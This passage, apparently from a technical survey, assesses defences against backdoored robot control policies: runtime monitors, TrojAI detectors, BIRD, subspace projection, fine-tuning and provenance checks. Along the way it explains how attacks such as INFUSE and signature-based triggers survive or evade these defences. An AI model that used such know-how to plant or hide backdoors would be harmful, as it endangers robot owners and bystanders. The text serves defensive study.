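| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
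|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% | 0% |
| RND | 100% | 0% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% | 16.67% |
| FIPER | 100% | 26.67% |
| DUP-MS | 100% | 66.67% |
| Deep SVDD | 83.33% | 16.67% |
| LogpZO | 66.67% | 0% |
| DeDe | 0% | 10% |
| TrustVLA | 0% | 8.33% |

RND did as well here as TMT, the best internal monitor. RND trains a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on normal data, and treats a large copying error as a sign of something unfamiliar. In this version its only input is the robot's state, so it uses nothing from inside the policy and is in effect an action monitor.

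RND failed completely against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks in simulation, so the real tasks were probably easier. If all four tasks involve similar movements, a reach towards the knife would stand out from the robot's position alone. The test shows that TMT can run on a physical arm, but not that an arm needs a detector this complex. The test is also small, since the percentages imply about 60 trigger-free rollouts, and no false alarms in 60 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

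### How many alarms would be real

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that contain a trigger, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contains the trigger. At its rates for GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, TMT would catch about 83 of the 100 triggered rollouts in every 100,000. It would also raise about 8,560 false alarms among the 99,900 normal ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be real. A robot that did 200 tasks a day would stop for a false alarm about 17 times a day and meet a trigger about once every five days, so its owner would probably switch the monitor off.

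On familiar tasks, the same calculation gives about 14%. TrustVLA's figures for GoBA on unfamiliar tasks show that it flagged normal rollouts more often than triggered ones, so an alarm there would be evidence against a trigger.

For half of TMT's alarms to be real at this trigger rate, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%, or one in 1,200 trigger-free rollouts. Showing that a detector has a rate that low would take about 3,600 trigger-free rollouts with no alarms. The largest test here, TrustVLA's 2,000 trigger-free rollouts with no alarms, comes fairly close, but those rollouts came from familiar tasks.

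The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Most policies presumably have no backdoor, and every alarm on those is false. An attacker who has planted a backdoor and can reach the robot may show it the trigger repeatedly, which would make alarms on that robot far more likely to be correct.

### How much time an alarm leaves

*TMT* measures delay in policy queries, from the appearance of the trigger to the first alarm. To convert this into seconds, multiply by the number of actions in a chunk and divide by the number of actions that the robot carries out per second:

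$$\text{delay in seconds} = \text{queries} \times \frac{\text{actions per chunk}}{\text{actions per second}}.$$

The paper gives neither number, so assume chunks of eight actions and 20 actions per second, which makes each query last 0.4 seconds. On unfamiliar tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, the average delays are then:

| Attack | Delay in queries | Delay in seconds (assumed robot) |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0 | 0 |
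| GoBA | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| DropVLA | 5.68 | 2.27 |

With chunks of 50 actions at 50 actions per second, each query would cover one second, and the DropVLA delay would be 5.7 seconds. All these averages exclude rollouts in which no alarm followed the trigger.

A delay of zero means the alarm comes from the same query that produces the first bad action chunk. The robot can discard the chunk if it waits for the check before moving. The wait is short because the token branch takes about 3 milliseconds. A trigger that appears in the middle of a chunk gives the attacker no extra time before detection, because it can't affect the policy until the next query, when the check also runs.

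For DropVLA, the alarm usually comes too late. The gripper typically takes three to five control steps to open, which is at most a quarter of a second on the assumed robot. If the arm is holding a glass, the glass will have hit the floor well before an alarm at 2.27 seconds. The alarm could still stop the robot from trying again.

GoBA leaves more time to stop the attack because the arm has to travel to the box, grasp it and carry it away. An alarm after a tenth of a second would stop the arm before it reached the box. But the delay depends heavily on the model. With GoBA planted in VLA-Adapter, TMT took 9.92 queries on average to raise an alarm, or about four seconds on the same assumptions, and by then the arm could already be holding the box.

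## Testing and cleaning a policy before it is used

A buyer who tests a policy before using it has more time than a runtime monitor, and a failed test harms nobody. But the attacker decides when the trigger appears, so the buyer has to find it without help.

Running the policy in many scenes is unlikely to find it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a maze task from TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The maze's walls get random colours in every run, and the trigger is a particular pattern of nine colours. If each square can have one of five colours, there are $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ patterns, and the chance of meeting the trigger at least once in $n$ runs is

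$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}953{,}125}\right)^n.$$

A full LIBERO test of 2,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 5.9 million runs, or 11 years on a real robot at one minute per run. A simulator is faster, but this tester already knows that the trigger is a pattern of nine colours. The tester of a kitchen robot doesn't know even that. Trying 10,000 household objects one at a time takes 10,000 runs, and trying every pair takes about 50 million.

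If a tester sees no strange behaviour in 2,000 trigger-free runs, they can be fairly confident that it occurs in fewer than 0.15% of similar runs. This is little evidence of how the policy will behave in a scene that an attacker has arranged.

### TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds

TrojAI ran as a series of competitions. The organisers trained many networks, some clean and some backdoored, and gave the teams labelled examples. The teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on networks the teams had never seen. The table covers three rounds with policies trained by reinforcement learning. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates backdoored policies from clean ones, and a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

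| Round | Task | Trigger | Policies | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Lava World (2023) | Cross a grid without touching lava | A cross of lava squares | 296 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory (2024) | Remember an object and walk to its match | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium (2024) | Drive a wheeled robot to a target | Other moving objects flank or follow the robot | 80 | 0.950 |

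The averages include only detectors that reached a minimum score, so they show what good detectors achieved, not what a typical one did.

Safety Gymnasium is the closest of the three to real robotics. The simulated robot steers with two wheels and senses its surroundings with a laser scanner, and the trigger makes it drive into an obstacle it should avoid. A detector that recognises such a policy before it is used would be very useful, but the competition gave the teams help that a buyer rarely has.

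Some detectors used *weight analysis*, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the network's weights without running the network. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, showed that a simple version can work. They write the weights as one long list and keep the 1,000 that best separate clean from backdoored examples. If $\theta$ is the shortened list, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

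$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \theta + b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the labelled networks. The method scored 1.00 on an earlier reinforcement-learning round and 0.89 on Randomized Lava World, where the best rival scored 1.0.

The method generally needed about 50 labelled networks. In an object-detection round where the test networks differed from the examples and had different triggers, its score fell to 0.52. The buyer of a robot policy usually has one checkpoint and no labelled examples. To use this method, they would have to train dozens of similar policies, plant backdoors in some, and hope that the real attacker's backdoor resembled theirs.

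*Trigger reconstruction*, which TrojAI calls trigger inversion, uses an algorithm to search for a small change that makes the network misbehave when applied to many inputs. In the object-detection round where weight analysis failed, the only detector to score above 0.8 used this approach. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful method, especially for larger networks, though it needs far more computation.

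The search for a trigger can also raise false alarms, because it may find weaknesses that clean networks have too. For example, a network that has only seen cows on grass may misjudge a cow on a beach. TrojAI calls such weaknesses "natural" trojans.

Two other results suggest that robot policies will be harder to check than the competition policies were. In Colorful Memory, the detectors correctly classified 94.9% of the policies that earned lower rewards without the trigger, but only 85.4% of those that earned higher rewards. A backdoored policy is therefore harder to catch if the attacker trains it well. In a round with language models that follow instructions, the detectors scored below 0.6. A VLA contains a large language model or something close to it, so this result is probably a better guide to robot policies than the scores for small maze policies.

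### Searching for a trigger through the reward

Two defences, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2023) and *SHINE* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), look for backdoors in reinforcement-learning policies through their effect on reward. *PolicyCleanse* trains an opponent to make the suspect policy's reward collapse, so it finds only triggers that consist of an opponent's behaviour. *SHINE* uses recorded episodes in which the trigger appeared, which makes it more useful after an incident than before first use. It identifies which moments and which parts of the observation most affected the final reward, then retrains the policy to resist the trigger that these suggest.

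In 2023, Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD*, described a method that needs neither an opponent nor a recorded attack. It uses the *value network*, which many algorithms train alongside the policy to predict future reward. If an attacker pays the policy a large reward for the target action, the value network learns to expect a high reward whenever the trigger appears. BIRD then works as follows:

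1. It searches for a small, compact change to the observation that raises the predicted reward.
2. It adds this change to every observation in a clean environment and measures the real reward. If the reward falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, BIRD flags the policy.
3. It resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the change, then retrains the policy with the change present.

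The table shows average scores in two Atari games, before and after treatment.

| Treatment | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Q\*bert, no trigger | Q\*bert, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 8 | 13,488 | 150 |
| More training without the trigger | 317 | 11 | 13,151 | 173 |
| BIRD | 320 | 269 | 13,389 | 12,694 |

Further training in a clean environment left the backdoor in place, while BIRD restored most of the lost score. BIRD's third step, which resets neurons activated by the trigger, doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger because the real and reconstructed versions activate many of the same neurons. In a team combat game, this step raised the win rate under the real trigger to 90.7%, compared with 6.7% for retraining alone.

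BIRD's detection results varied more. Each test had five clean and five backdoored policies, and the team scored the results by F1. On Q\*bert, BIRD scored 0.909, which means it caught all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean policy. In a contest where one simulated body tries to get past another, it scored 0.667, the same score a detector would get by flagging every policy.

BIRD depends on the trigger raising the predicted reward, but an attacker can design a backdoor whose trigger doesn't. In the go-or-stop task, the ordinary start state has a value of 9. The table shows what a value network that had learned the exact values would predict for the same state with the trigger in view, based on calculations rather than tests.

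| Attack | Value of the triggered start | Does the trigger raise the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward of 20 for stopping, −20 for going | 20 | Yes, clearly |
| Fixed reward of 5 for stopping, −5 for going | 5 | No |
| SleeperNets | 1 | No |
| Q-Incept | 10 | Slightly |
| Daze (never touches the reward) | 9 | No |

Even the simplest attack escapes the first step if the attacker keeps the reward just large enough to work.

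BIRD's second step also misses harm that barely reduces the reward. A robot that delivers the right cup but carries it over someone's laptop may still get full reward. Most VLAs learn from demonstrations and have no value network, so BIRD can't be applied to them directly.

### Removing everything unfamiliar from the observation

A defender can also clean every observation without first finding the trigger. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) record observations from clean runs and find the directions in which those observations vary most. The policy then receives only the part of each observation that lies in the *safe subspace*, the space these directions span.

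Suppose an observation consists of three numbers, and only the first two vary in clean runs. The defence removes a trigger that adds (0, 0, 5), because it resets the third number to its usual value. If the trigger adds (3, 0, 4) instead, (3, 0, 0) remains and may still activate the backdoor.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee under these main assumptions:

- The trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, and the triggered observations have a limited average size.
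- The trigger changes what the policy perceives but not the world itself.
- Without the trigger, the policy behaves like an optimal one, and a small change in the observation can change its behaviour only slightly.

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, restate the guarantee in a study of policies that manage mobile-phone networks. With high probability, the cleaned policy's return under attack falls short of the optimal return by at most

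$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\lambda_{d+1} + \lambda_{d+2} + \dots + \lambda_D} + \epsilon.$$

Here $D$ is the total number of directions and $d$ is the number the defence keeps. Each $\lambda$ is the variance of clean observations along a discarded direction, $L$ limits how sharply the policy responds to a change in its observation, and $\epsilon$ is an error that shrinks as the defender collects more clean data.

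The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, but the fraction in front of the square root equals $10{,}000\,L$. If $L$ is 1, the bound rules out nothing unless the discarded variance is below 0.0001.

The first two assumptions fail when the trigger is an ordinary object. If mugs appear in the clean runs, much of a trigger mug's image lies inside the safe subspace and reaches the policy. For the same reason, the defence removed a white square from the Breakout screen but left a trigger made from a missing tile. An object such as a box on a table is also a physical obstacle, so if the defence did erase it from the image, the arm might run into it.

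Uddin and colleagues measured how recovery depends on the first assumption. When they confined the trigger to directions outside the safe subspace, the defence restored all the lost return for four attacks. They then let the trigger alter the same readings that vary in normal use. The second column shows the size of the trigger's component outside the safe subspace, relative to the whole trigger.

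| Attack | Part of the trigger outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% |

Recovery was poor even when two thirds of the trigger lay outside the subspace. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean observations, recovered at least 94% in every case. It can learn relationships between readings that a flat subspace can't represent. But a robot's autoencoder trained on scenes with mugs in them would probably reproduce a trigger mug too.

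The projection can also remove information that the policy needs. In BIRD's comparison on Breakout, the projection raised the policy's score with the trigger present from 8 to 140, but lowered its score without the trigger from 298 to 142.

### Backdoors that testing provably cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what testing can achieve. Their first construction uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for another part, and changes its answer if it is.

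If nobody without the key can forge a signature, a tester who submits inputs and sees only the outputs can't find, in any practical amount of time, an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

The theorem is about classifiers, but the argument extends to robot policies, because a rollout is a series of inputs and outputs and the same signature check could switch a policy to different actions. If a supplier controls the whole model, no practical amount of behavioural testing can guarantee that the policy has no backdoor.

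Despite this result, some backdoors in robots may be detectable, since someone who can inspect the network might find the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who sees all the weights and training data, under a standard cryptographic assumption. But that proof covers only a simple kind of model built from random features, not the deep networks that control robots.

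A signature also has to reach the policy with every bit correct, which is difficult through a camera. Changes in lighting and viewing angle alter nearly every pixel, so a mug on a table can't supply a particular string of bits. A printed code might, but only if the policy could read it reliably. If a mug triggers the backdoor from many angles, many different images can set it off, so a tester has a better chance of finding one.

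The theorem also says nothing about what happens after the trigger appears, when an action monitor may still notice the robot's movements.

### Fine-tuning that leaves the backdoor in place

Owners often fine-tune a downloaded VLA on clean demonstrations from their own robot. Whether this removes a backdoor depends on where the backdoor is in the network. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of several VLAs changes during fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce actions or read the robot's joints. Their attack, INFUSE, plants the backdoor only in the stable parts.

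The table shows attack success rates after the victim has fine-tuned the model on clean data. The last row comes from a physical Franka arm.

| Model | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5 | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The real tasks were hard even for an untampered model, which succeeded in 29.3% of trials. The INFUSE model succeeded in 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it.

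Clean fine-tuning does weaken some backdoors. After fine-tuning, the same kind of backdoor had an attack success rate of 42.2% when the team planted it throughout OpenVLA and 10.8% when they planted it only in the parts that change most. But an owner who doesn't know how the attacker planted the backdoor can't tell whether fine-tuning has removed it.

Simple countermeasures did little against INFUSE. Its attack success rate was still 87.5% after heavy image compression and 90.4% after resetting a fifth of the network's modules. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning, but this may not separate backdoored models from clean ones, because the modules INFUSE uses barely change in clean models either.

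### When a lower attack success rate means little

A repair can lower the attack success rate without making the robot work again. INFUSE uses the same measure as BadVLA:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{suspect policy's success with the trigger}}{\text{clean policy's success with the trigger}}\right) \times \frac{\text{suspect policy's success without it}}{\text{clean policy's success without it}},$$

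with an upper limit of 100%. Suppose a clean policy succeeds in 95% of runs with or without the trigger object in view. The backdoored policy succeeds in 95% without the trigger and 5% with it, so its attack success rate is 94.7%. A bad repair then damages the policy until it succeeds in only 30% of runs without the trigger and still 5% with it. The attack success rate falls to 29.9%, although the robot does no better when the trigger appears and much worse when it doesn't.

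The attack success rate can also be well above zero when there is little sign of an attack. After fine-tuning, one of the comparison models in the INFUSE study succeeded in 76.0% of LIBERO-Object runs without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger made no visible difference, but the formula gives an attack success rate of 15.3% because the model had become worse in general.

Targeted attack success rates have a similar weakness. If a repair leaves the arm unable to grasp anything, the arm can't move the attacker's box, and the rate drops to zero. To show that a repair worked, researchers need to report how often the robot completes its assigned task with and without the trigger.

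### Teaching the policy to ignore a known trigger

*TMT* reports both of those rates for a repair called *self-distillation*, which trains the backdoored policy on its own good behaviour and so needs no separate clean policy. A frozen copy of the policy, the teacher, sees the scene without the trigger and chooses an action. The software carries out that action in two matching simulations, one with the trigger and one without. A second copy, the student, learns to choose the teacher's action in both.

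If $o$ is the ordinary observation, $\tilde{o}$ the matching one with the trigger, and $u$ the instruction, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o,u) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u) \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde{o},u) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u) \rVert^2.$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the student to act as if the trigger were absent. The table shows how often the robot completed its assigned task on LIBERO-Long.

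| Backdoor | No trigger, before | Trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

The repair restored nearly all of the performance lost to three quite different backdoors, although *TMT* calls the results preliminary. The main limitation is that the defender must already be able to reproduce the trigger, so the method can repair a policy only after an incident or a successful search has revealed it.

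Retraining a policy on an approximate copy of the trigger may not remove the backdoor. *BIRD* reports that when policies were retrained on reconstructed triggers without resetting any neurons, the real triggers often still worked. *TMT* doesn't report whether a student trained with one toxic box also ignores a different box, or whether a second backdoor with another trigger would survive.

Teaching the robot to act as if an object were absent can also be unsafe. The teacher's actions come from a scene without the toxic box, so if the box stands between the arm and the soup, the student may learn to reach straight into it. A defender could leave out such scenes or have a planner supply a path around the box.

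### Controls on data, simulators and checkpoints

Because no test reliably finds an unknown trigger, it also matters where a policy's parts came from. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin with runtime filtering and monitoring. They add that no single organisation can fully vet all the public data and pretrained models it uses.

The table applies this advice to robots. The entries are inferences from how the attacks work, not test results.

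| What the owner receives | Possible control | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Record who made each one, and review them against the instructions | Toxic-box recordings, where the arm does a different task | One or two recordings with a brief gripper error |
| Simulator | Build it from reviewed code, and compare its steps with a second simulator | Daze, which discards or replaces some of the policy's actions | A fault that both simulators share |
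| Training software | Fix the exact version, and review components such as the rollout buffer | A tampered buffer that plants a backdoor in every run | Tampering that the reviewers overlook |
| Checkpoint | Check the publisher's signature and the network's design | An altered copy under a similar name | A backdoor that the publisher planted or inherited |

Reviewing demonstrations is practical for a small dataset. A person could watch all 432 recordings in the DropVLA experiment in under two hours, at 15 seconds each. Reviewing a million recordings would take more than 4,000 hours, so the owner would have to rely on samples or automatic checks. A sample would probably miss an attack that needs only one or two recordings.

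The publisher of a checkpoint can compute a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it. The owner can then confirm that the download is the file the publisher released. This check would catch a stranger who edits a few weights and uploads the result under a similar name. It wouldn't catch INFUSE, where the attacker controls the model before its release, or a backdoor that an honest publisher picked up from poisoned data.

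To rule out those cases, the owner needs evidence of how the publisher trained the model, such as signed records of the data, the code and the starting checkpoint. Such records can't prove that the data were clean, but owners can use them to work out which robots are affected if someone later finds a poisoned dataset or a malicious simulator.
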